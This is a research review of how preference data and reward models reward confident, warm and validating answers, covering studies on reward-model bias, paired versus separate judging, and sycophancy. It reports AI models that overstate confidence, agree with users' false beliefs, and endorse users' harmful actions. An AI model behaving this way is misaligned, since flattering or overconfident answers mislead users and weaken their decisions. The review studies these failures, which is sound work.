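Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. These counts don't control for whether the answers were correct, so some doubtful answers may have lost because they were worse. The bias could still matter a good deal, because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw questions about little-known capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time whether the opening expressed certainty or was plain, but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt.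 Training that only removes expressions of doubt could therefore make readers trust an assistant about as much as if it claimed to be certain.

A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference than the raters did, although the answers the raters compared also differed in many other ways. Zhou and colleagues tested the model on questions about capital cities and found average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, the plain statement would beat the doubtful one more than 99% of the time.

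Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence by using identical answers. They attached a random confidence rating to each copy, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other, and had reward models score both. The models consistently scored the copy with the higher rating higher, whether the answer was originally chosen or rejected. Preference datasets rarely contain such numerical ratings, so the reward models probably didn't learn this from raters who rewarded high numbers. More likely, they generalized a preference for confidence that they had learned from ordinary language.

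Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt. When the correct answer was stated with doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. This second error is more harmful because it can penalise an assistant for being right and honest about its doubts.

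### Stated confidence after training

Zhou and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-3. The original model and a version trained on example answers expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

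It is less clear that this made the ratings a worse guide to accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Leng and colleagues write that standard reinforcement learning increased this error, but with Llama 3 8B it fell in nine of their twelve comparisons. On a set of school maths problems, when the model reasoned step by step, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 and accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. A model that gave full confidence to every answer would have had errors of 0.45 and 0.26, so the improvement came from solving more problems, and the model's confidence remained almost useless for spotting wrong answers.

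Leng and colleagues then trained the reward model further, without new human labels, to favour high ratings on chosen answers and low ratings on rejected ones. Reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model usually reduced calibration error compared with standard training.

Models could word their answers better, because they often contain information about their own reliability that the answers leave out. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's internal confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, this measure was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' normal explanations were more confident in the right answer only about 59% or 60% of the time.

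Longer explanations made people trust the answers more without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones, so length can act as a surface cue, much as confident wording can. But when Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct. Readers can therefore use expressions of doubt well when those expressions reflect the model's own uncertainty.

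### Whether current models still overstate their confidence

Recent models still give few warnings when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that they expressed no doubt in 75.3% of wrong answers, although only 2.1% of wrong answers fell into its most assertive category. Most of the problem is therefore missing doubt rather than overly assertive wording, as the preference datasets would suggest. The models expressed doubt in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, which makes doubt a weak signal of error. Asking for a confidence rating may not help much either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), confidence ratings from five of six frontier models were not a useful guide to whether their answers were right, though the paper tested only the narrow task of guessing an author's age.

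It is harder to establish how much of this comes from preference training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with the assistants their developers built from them. Average calibration error rose from about 6 percentage points to 22 in the usual chat format. The assistants were also 16 to 27 points more confident on average, depending on the confidence measure, in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. But turning a model into an assistant involves several kinds of training, and the study did not separate preference training from the rest. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traced inflated confidence to a small set of components inside models, also left the comparison before and after RLHF to future work.

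Human preferences can't be the only cause of overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models on maths problems using several kinds of reward, none based on human preferences. Rewarding correct answers alone produced the most overconfidence, because a model lost nothing by claiming to be certain when it was wrong. Rewards that also took the stated confidence into account produced well-calibrated models. So even if raters stopped penalising doubt, developers who train heavily on correctness would still need to reward models for expressing doubt accurately.

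## The same answers judged in pairs and one at a time

The raters in the studies so far always compared answers, so we can't tell from their judgments whether the paired format itself makes tone matter more. An experimenter can find out by collecting both paired choices and separate scores for the same answers. But a preference for style can distort scores as easily as choices, so it helps to work out first when comparing answers would add further bias.

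### When a comparison adds bias

Suppose the questioning answer about the restaurant is better, but the warm answer has the more appealing style. Let the log-odds that a rater chooses the questioning answer equal its advantage in quality minus the warm answer's advantage in style. These log-odds are the difference between the two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula.

With a quality gap of 2 and a style gap of 1, the log-odds are 1, and the rater chooses the better answer 73% of the time. If the quality gap shrinks to 0.2 and the style gap stays at 1, the log-odds fall to −0.8 and the figure drops to 31%. The rater likes style as much as before, but the quality gap is now too small to outweigh the style gap. Close pairs like this are common in preference data because both answers often come from the same model.

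Suppose the rater instead sees one answer at a time and scores each by adding its quality and style. In the close case, if we count only the differences between the answers, the better answer scores 0.2 and the stylish one scores 1. The stylish answer leads by 0.8, as it did in the comparison. Scores computed this way have the same bias as the comparison, and a reward model trained on them would learn it.

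Pairing makes the rater less likely to choose the better answer if seeing the answers together leads the rater to give style more weight. The table shows how often the rater would choose the better answer if that weight doubled.

| | Quality gap of 2 | Quality gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight on style as in separate scoring | 73% | 31% |
| Double the weight on style | 50% | 14% |

Pairing can also add bias when a rater thinks two answers are equally good but has to choose one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rater could give both a 6. If the rater always breaks ties by choosing the friendlier answer, the labels will favour friendliness.

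### Model judges and rewritten answers

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested both possibilities with language models as raters. They used four open-weight judges, a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In the paired format, a judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and could choose either answer or declare a tie. In the absolute format, it saw one answer and scored it from 1 to 7.

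The researchers had other models rewrite answers to add one of three distractors, meaning features that should not affect the verdict. One rewrite made the answer more assertive, one made it wordier and more complex, and one, labelled sycophantic, made it very polite and supportive. For all three, the researchers told the models to keep the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes.

The first dataset was MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing, reasoning and maths, with answers from six models. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the one it had rejected, and asked again. The table gives the share of cases in which the preference changed, averaged over the four judges.

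| Rewrite of the rejected answer | Judged in pairs | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Polite and supportive | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The large gap between the formats appeared for every judge. Oddly, though, three very different rewrites had almost the same effect. Some of the original answers came from weak early models, and the model that rewrote them was much more capable, so any rewrite may have made them read better. A neutral rewrite by the same model would have shown how many verdicts changed for reasons other than assertiveness, wordiness or politeness. We also can't call every changed verdict a mistake, because MT-Bench has no objectively correct verdict for most pairs.

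The second dataset avoids that problem. It has 400 prompts, each combining a question with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The researchers told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. The original and rewritten answers were supposed to follow all of them, so the right verdict was a tie. When the judges compared the answers in pairs, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties. When they scored the same answers separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time.

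The matching scores are weak evidence that the judge was any better at ignoring style, because a judge that gave almost every answer a 7 would also produce ties. The answers were also not always equal. In one published example, one rule forbids saying "yes" or "no" and another asks for more than five capitalised words. The assertive version uses "no" twice, which breaks the first rule on a literal reading, and has more than twice as many capitalised words as the original. A judge asked which answer follows the rules better would have reasons other than tone to prefer one of them.

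Tripathi and colleagues answered the first of these objections by testing worse answers. They wrote one answer that followed all three rules and others that broke one, two or all three, then made the bad answers more assertive. Without the assertive rewrite, the two larger judges mostly ranked the good answer above the bad one in both formats. With it, their accuracy fell sharply when they compared answers in pairs, especially if the bad answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed when they scored answers separately.

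This is the best evidence that comparing answers changes how much style counts. A coarse scale could explain why equally good answers get equal scores, but a judge that couldn't tell answers apart would have failed this test. If style had the same weight in both formats, a broken rule that outweighed an assertive tone when answers were scored one at a time should usually have outweighed it when they were compared in pairs too.

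The result is still narrow, because the test with worse answers covered only assertiveness and only formatting rules. A judge can check a formatting rule without seeing another answer, which gave separate scoring an advantage it wouldn't have on a question about investing in a restaurant.

The polite rewrite also tests less than its label suggests, because it adds praise and warmth but not agreement with a false belief. In one example, the rewritten answer thanks the user for "this interesting problem" and gives the same number as before. Applied to the restaurant answers, this rewrite would add thanks and encouragement, but it wouldn't make the questioning answer accept the 30% return.

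The results apply most directly to developers who use models to label preference data. People may behave differently, and so may stronger models.

### When model judges do better in pairs

Earlier work had found that the better judging format depends on the answers. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench for ordinary answers and LLMBar-Adversarial for deceptive ones. In each of LLMBar-Adversarial's 319 pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

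| Judge | Deceptive answers, scored separately | Deceptive answers, in pairs | Ordinary answers, scored separately | Ordinary answers, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

On deceptive answers, the weakest judge was much less accurate when comparing pairs than when scoring answers one at a time, and did worse than a coin flip. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 2 percentage points lower in pairs. On ordinary answers, every judge did better in pairs. Part of that advantage probably comes from the scoring scale, because two answers with the same whole-number score counted as a tie even when people had preferred one of them.

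Jeong and colleagues also looked at why the judges chose deceptive answers. They asked judges to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but chose it anyway. These judges gave the flaw too little weight, as the calculation above would predict if comparison increases the weight on style.

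A further test suggests that seeing both answers together can make a model judge them less accurately. When GPT-4o mini assessed each answer in turn with both in view, its accuracy on deceptive pairs was 69%. When it assessed each answer without seeing the other, and then compared the two, its accuracy rose to 78%. GPT-4o was equally accurate either way.

The pattern extends beyond text. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six models that judge the quality of recorded speech, five of which could compare two clips. All five preferred a clip made 6 decibels louder to the original, although the added volume does not improve the speech. They chose the louder version 58% of the time on average, counting ties as half. One of them, SQ-LLM, preferred the louder version 59% of the time after giving both versions identical scores.

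Huo and colleagues interpret results like this as evidence that pairs reveal a preference that separate scores hide. SQ-LLM scored clips in whole numbers from 1 to 5, so a slight preference for loud speech might never move a clip from 3 to 4. If so, the paired format did not create the bias. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored clips from 1 to 10, had the strongest preference for louder clips in pairs, at 62%. Its separate scores were slightly lower for the louder clips, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A coarse scale is a less convincing explanation for this result, although random variation in the scores could still hide a small preference.

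Human listeners heard some of the same clips, but only in pairs. They preferred louder clips 61% of the time, about as often as the judges did. When two sentences had the same meaning, the judges preferred the one with fuller wording 71% of the time, compared with 55% for the listeners. The judges also slightly preferred cheerful delivery to neutral, while the listeners leaned toward neutral. Model judges can therefore give surface cues more weight than people do, and an effect of format may be smaller in human raters than in models.

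Choices between near-equal answers would do less harm if they were random. Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each and also score each answer out of 10, again 50 times. The average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict on that pair. But a minority of very unstable pairs accounted for most of this average, and for the median question the figure was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other.

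So the judges usually had a consistent preference between answers they scored almost the same. They may have noticed real differences that didn't show in the scores because the scores were bunched above 9, or they may have liked one answer's style. The experiment did not vary style, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

### Ratings and rankings from people

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human ratings and rankings of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. For the ratings, people scored answers on a scale from 1 to 7. For the rankings, they saw two of the answers and chose one or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the ratings and rankings favoured the same answer. They repeated this with GPT-3.5 as the rater, using about 42,000 comparisons, compared with 500 for people.

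The two formats disagreed in 59% of the human comparisons and 58% of GPT-3.5's. In most of these cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, rather than the two picking opposite winners. The table shows the human results.

| Outcome for the same two answers | Share of human comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
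| The formats favoured different answers | 14.2% |

Even the 14% of outright reversals may not come from the format, because raters often disagree when they use the same one. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the human ratings and rankings in the table agree 63% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two figures may combine raters' judgments differently, but it gives little reason to think that switching formats changed the preferences more than switching raters would have.

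Human raters also called answers equal much more often than Tripathi and colleagues' judges did. They declared a tie in 31% of rankings and gave both answers the same rating in 41% of pairs. The answers in this study differed in content, so if anything ties should have been rarer. People who can declare a tie may therefore avoid some of the arbitrary choices that model judges make.

The study doesn't establish a general rule about which format favours style. Its abstract reports that people gave denser answers higher ratings when scoring them one at a time but preferred accuracy when comparing pairs. In an example from the paper, however, raters who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored them separately marked the dense one down, partly for not following the instructions. Either pattern could be real for particular answers.

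Bansal and colleagues found that the advantage of training on rankings rather than ratings depended on how people evaluated the answers. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People compared the selected answers with those of a stronger OpenAI model. Unselected Alpaca answers won 34% of these comparisons, answers selected using ratings won 39%, and answers selected using rankings won 45%. When people scored the answers separately, the advantage of rankings disappeared, and both methods improved on unselected answers by about 4 or 5 points.

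A developer who trains and tests on pairs could therefore overestimate the improvement. But people comparing pairs may have noticed real improvements that a seven-point scale didn't capture, so the extra wins didn't necessarily come from style. Also, all the feedback used for training came from GPT-3.5.

### What a second answer helps people judge

Psychologists have compared joint evaluation, where people see the options together, with separate evaluation, where each person sees only one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those shown the dictionary in good condition tended to offer more.

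Hsee attributes this to how easily people can judge each feature by itself. Anyone knows that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. When they see a second dictionary, they can compare the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

A further experiment changed how easy a feature was to judge while leaving the products the same. Students priced two CD players, either together or separately. One had better sound and the other held more discs. The only information about sound was a technical measure of distortion. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound, while among students who saw only one, the player that held more discs drew higher offers. When Hsee told students the range of distortion on the market, the better-sounding player drew higher offers in both formats, because students no longer needed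 a second player to interpret the distortion figure.

This suggests that comparing answers could reduce the influence of surface cues on preference data. Readers can recognise praise or a friendly tone in a single answer, but they have more trouble noticing what a confident answer leaves out, such as the warning that a new restaurant may pay its investors nothing for years. The strongest argument for pairs is that a second answer can expose a flaw in the first.

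A comparison can also make small differences in style more noticeable. A plain answer may seem friendly until the rater sees it beside a warmer one, and the word "probably" may look like weakness only next to an answer without it. If the two answers give different figures and the rater can't check either, the rater knows that one must be wrong but not which, and may trust the one that sounds more certain. Hsee's theory therefore predicts that comparison helps when substance is harder to judge alone than style, and hurts when style is harder. The theory also fits Tripathi and colleagues' results, because their judges could check formatting rules without a second answer and had little to gain from seeing one.

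A review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, includes another reason to expect separate judgments to reward flattery. In one experiment, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw both options, 75% found it more acceptable to receive $600 while the neighbour got $800 than for each to receive $500. When they rated the options one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Max Bazerman and colleagues suggested that people rely more on what they want when they see one option, and more on what they think they should want when they compare options. A user might want to hear that the restaurant plan is excellent but know they should hear about the risks. Hsee and colleagues find the idea appealing but note that it is often hard to say in advance which feature people "want" and which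 they think they "should" prefer.

Evidence from other human judgments also favours pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both in pairs and one at a time. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from pairs (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they came from ratings (0.70). The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) also found more agreement when people compared two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

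Agreement is useful evidence, but raters who all fall for a confident tone will also agree with each other. The painting study has some evidence of accuracy too. The experts sorted paintings into high, medium and low quality through discussion, and rankings from pairs put sets of three in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for ratings. But nobody had altered the worse paintings to make them more appealing, so the study did not test accuracy under manipulation.

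### An experiment with human raters

No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI answers in both formats while controlling for the answers' tone. When a developer replaces pairs with scores, raters stop seeing a second answer and also start scoring instead of choosing, so such an experiment would have to separate the effects of these two changes. Hsee and colleagues describe research in which the kind of response mattered even though everyone saw several products at once. People choosing a microwave oven favoured a cheap one, while people rating how likely they were to buy each oven favoured a better and more expensive one.

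Seeing a second answer can also matter when the judge doesn't have to choose between the two. *MENLO* (2025) tested how well model judges could grade whether answers in 47 languages read as if a native speaker had written them. The judges graded more accurately when they saw two answers and gave each its own grade than when they saw only one, even if the single answer came with graded examples.

The human experiment would therefore need four groups, with raters assigned at random:

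| What raters see | What they do |
|---|---|
| One answer | Score it |
| Two answers | Score each |
| Two answers | Choose one or declare a tie |
| Two answers | Choose one, with no ties |

The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of seeing another answer. The next comparison would measure the effect of choosing instead of scoring, and the last the effect of not allowing ties. With a scale from 0 to 100, raters would be less likely to give two answers the same score only because there was no number in between. Each rater should see only one version of an answer, since someone who remembers the plain version while scoring the warm one is already comparing them.

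The answers would need to vary in quality and style independently. The researchers could start with pairs in which experts had confirmed that the answers differed by a large flaw, by a small flaw or not at all. They would then add praise, confidence or warmth to one answer and rewrite the other neutrally, to control for the effects of rewriting. Accepting a user's false belief should be a separate condition, because it changes the answer's content as well as its style.

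Researchers could compare the formats better by measuring how large a flaw a cue can offset than by counting changed preferences, since a choice can flip when a score barely moves. In the calculation above, a style gap of 1 offsets a quality gap of 1 when style has its normal weight, and a quality gap of 2 when comparison doubles that weight. Researchers could estimate this offset in all four groups. If praise offset the same size of flaw in each, the paired format would be adding no bias, even if it made the existing bias easier to see.

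The experiment should also include people judging answers to their own questions, who might resent a warning that a stranger would welcome.

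## Warm and validating answers to personal questions

When someone writes about a quarrel or a bereavement, friendliness is part of a good answer, so a rater who prefers the warmer of two replies may be judging well. But warmth is a matter of tone, while validating someone means telling them that their feelings, beliefs or actions are justified, which may be untrue. A good friend can warmly tell someone that they behaved badly, but a language model trained to be warm may validate them instead.

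### Models retrained to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, retrained five language models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, to imitate warmer replies. They had GPT-4o write these by rewording the replies in 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. *Nature* published the journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), in April 2026, with almost the same figures and an extra control.

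The researchers tested each model on questions with checkable answers, before and after retraining. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, so the rise of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract describes particular models and conditions.

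Ibrahim and colleagues then added sentences to the questions so that the user also expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the assistant or suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the assistant | 5.2 |
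| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several regressions, so the small differences between them mean little. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The original models also made more errors when users stated a false belief, and the table shows only the additional errors from warmth training.

Warmth training therefore did the most damage when users were sad, which is also when a kind answer is most appropriate. But a model could answer these questions both kindly and accurately. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. It could have offered sympathy and explained that the Earth is round.

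Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers checked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school maths, apart from a drop in the smallest model's general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also retrained two models for the preprint, and three for the journal version, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently.

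The cold models are good evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors, but that style included validating language as well as empathy and informality. The warm models were partly learning to tell users they were right, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of learning to sound friendly.

The models learned by imitating rewritten replies, without anyone choosing between answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that human raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they did not test this. A rater who picks the warmer of two equally accurate answers does no harm in that one case. But if training on such choices works like training on the rewritten replies, the model may still become less accurate, even though no rater preferred a false answer.

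### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured validation directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They gave 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 models and compared the answers with those written by Reddit users and professional columnists. A language model labelled whether each answer explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned, explicitly disapproved, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the share of approvals among the answers that explicitly approved or disapproved.

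Cheng and colleagues state in their abstract that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans, and news outlets have read this in two ways. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives it as "49 percent more likely", while The Decoder gives each model's gap in percentage points. The paper's data show that percentage points are right. In one set of prompts, the human endorsement rate was 39% and the models averaged 87%, which is a gap of 48 points but more than double the human rate. The 49 matches the average of this gap and the models' rates in the two other sets, which were 51% and 47%.

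The endorsement rate leaves out answers that neither approved nor disapproved, which were the majority. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the counts for each model in the preprint of the same title, so readers can include every answer.

| Advice requests, all answers | People | 11 models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approved | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 68% | 72% |

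The models approved about twice as often as people did, but the larger difference is that they hardly ever disapproved. Some of the gap may also be because the people were strangers on Reddit, who can be harsher than a friend would be. One human answer in the preprint calls the person asking for advice toxic, selfish and deluded.

The 51% comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong, so the human rate is 0% by design. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up after themselves. The 47% is the models' endorsement rate for statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature, and it has no human comparison. Rates on these statements ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71%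 for DeepSeek. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and later models may behave differently.

### What validation did to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being the person in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read one AI answer, which either approved of the person's actions or agreed with the community that the person was in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The researchers had told the AI to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

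Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves. The table shows how ratings differed between participants who received validation and those who did not.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
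| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with an answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed with an AI | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had opinions about what had happened. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after a disapproving answer and 50% after a validating one.

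People nevertheless preferred the validating answers, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher. In the experiment on tone and the live chat, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the AI and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

The experiment on tone helps to separate warmth from validation. Its warm answers had the same content as the machine-like ones but sounded like a close friend. The warmer tone made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were in the right, their willingness to repair the conflict or their quality ratings. In the live chat, the researchers told both versions of the AI to be polite, respectful and empathic, so empathy alone can't explain the difference there either. People's views changed depending on whether the AI said they had acted well.

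It is harder to tell which of the two answers caused the difference, because the live chat had no neutral AI and no group that used no AI. Participants who were told their behaviour was morally unacceptable may have become less sure of themselves, while the validating AI may have left people roughly where they started. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval.

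Participants were not always mistaken to feel more in the right. The researchers had the community's verdict on the imagined conflicts, but for the real ones they deliberately asked about situations where either side could have a reasonable case, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party. Some participants may have owed no apology, and an AI that told them so would have been giving good advice. The concern is that the validating AI would have said this to everyone, including those who did owe one.

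### Neutral, default and critical assistants

Several of the same researchers later ran experiments with a neutral AI. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a validating AI or one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. The validating AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the *Science* paper, because blaming someone else isn't quite the same as thinking oneself in the right, but it suggests that disapproval may have caused some of the differences found there.

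The choice of comparison affects measures of preference too. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people gave average trust ratings of 5.17 to a chatbot that reinforced their opinions, 4.56 to one that opposed them, and 5.49 to a balanced one. Without the balanced chatbot, the results would have suggested that people trust whoever agrees with them, when they may just have disliked constant opposition.

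Most people use an assistant with its default behaviour, and two studies found that people respond to the default much as they do to an agreeable assistant. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. In the experiment, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

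Hall and Hart interpret the longer replies as a sign of deeper thinking. But people may also write more to defend themselves, since they have more to explain when a chatbot disagrees with them. And people can feel they have learned something when they haven't.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed opinions with an AI that was objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or left on its default setting. They rated the objective AI lower for respect and satisfaction than any of the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default. This could mean that the default already agrees as much as people like, or that people rate an AI lower for being blunt but not higher for extra agreement. The second possibility resembles the finding that raters mark down doubt without favouring explicit certainty.

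### What these ratings reveal about preference data

People rated validating answers highly, although these answers left them less willing to repair a conflict than critical answers did. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward validation whatever its effect on users. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened, but none of these experiments trained a model on people's ratings. They support the claim that people favour validation, but don't show how much training increases validation in models' answers.

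In most of these studies, each participant judged only one assistant, which is a form of absolute scoring, and validating assistants still scored higher. Replacing pairs with separate scores would therefore not remove the preference for validation, though it might be stronger or weaker in pairs.

In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues that came closest to a comparison, 500 people had short conversations with a validating, a neutral and a challenging AI, without knowing which was which. After trying all three, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the validating AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

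All three AIs had the same instructions about tone, but a second step removed any remaining validating or affirming language from the neutral AI's answers, so the neutral AI may have sounded colder as well as less approving. The question also differed from the one raters usually answer. People who chose the validating AI tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

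In another experiment by the same team, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a validating or neutral AI and rated its support. The validating AI scored higher on emotional support, recognizing people's strengths and giving them confidence about what to do next. The two AIs did not differ significantly on practical advice or new perspectives. People can evidently rate an answer as more comforting without rating it as more informative, but a single label for the better answer combines both judgments.

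All these people were users or imagined they were, while much preference data comes from hired raters. The experiments with imagined conflicts come closest to a hired rater's task, since paid participants judged answers to somebody else's problem. They also rated the validating answers higher. But the researchers had asked them to put themselves in the other person's place, and a rater working through a list of prompts may feel less involved. Ratings that people give their own conversations with deployed assistants match the live chats more closely.

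None of these experiments had raters choose between a warm and a plain version of the same advice. A warmer tone did not improve people's ratings when they saw one answer at a time, and the estimated effect of empathy in Anthropic's comparisons was also small. But rewriting an answer to be polite and supportive changed many more of the model judges' verdicts when the judges compared answers than when they scored them separately. If people behave like those judges, warmth could affect their choices between two answers even though it did not improve their ratings of single answers.

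### When comfort becomes manipulation

Some people need validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects online discussions of ChatGPT. One commenter, who had supported people with severe depression and trauma, described validation as "healing for the wounds in someone's identity". A person who has heard for years that their feelings don't count may take a neutral list of perspectives as one more dismissal. But in about 9% of the discussions, people expressed serious concerns, mostly that the assistant would endorse harmful thoughts without a reality check.

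The best evidence on whether the comfort lasts comes from a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people discussed personal problems with a validating, neutral or challenging AI in 12 conversations. After talking to the validating AI, people felt more understood and were in a better mood. But by the end of the study, they felt no more understood by other people than users of the neutral AI, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The participants were a cross-section of American adults, and the researchers chose topics in which the user might be making an unwise decision. People in severe distress could benefit more, or be harmed more.

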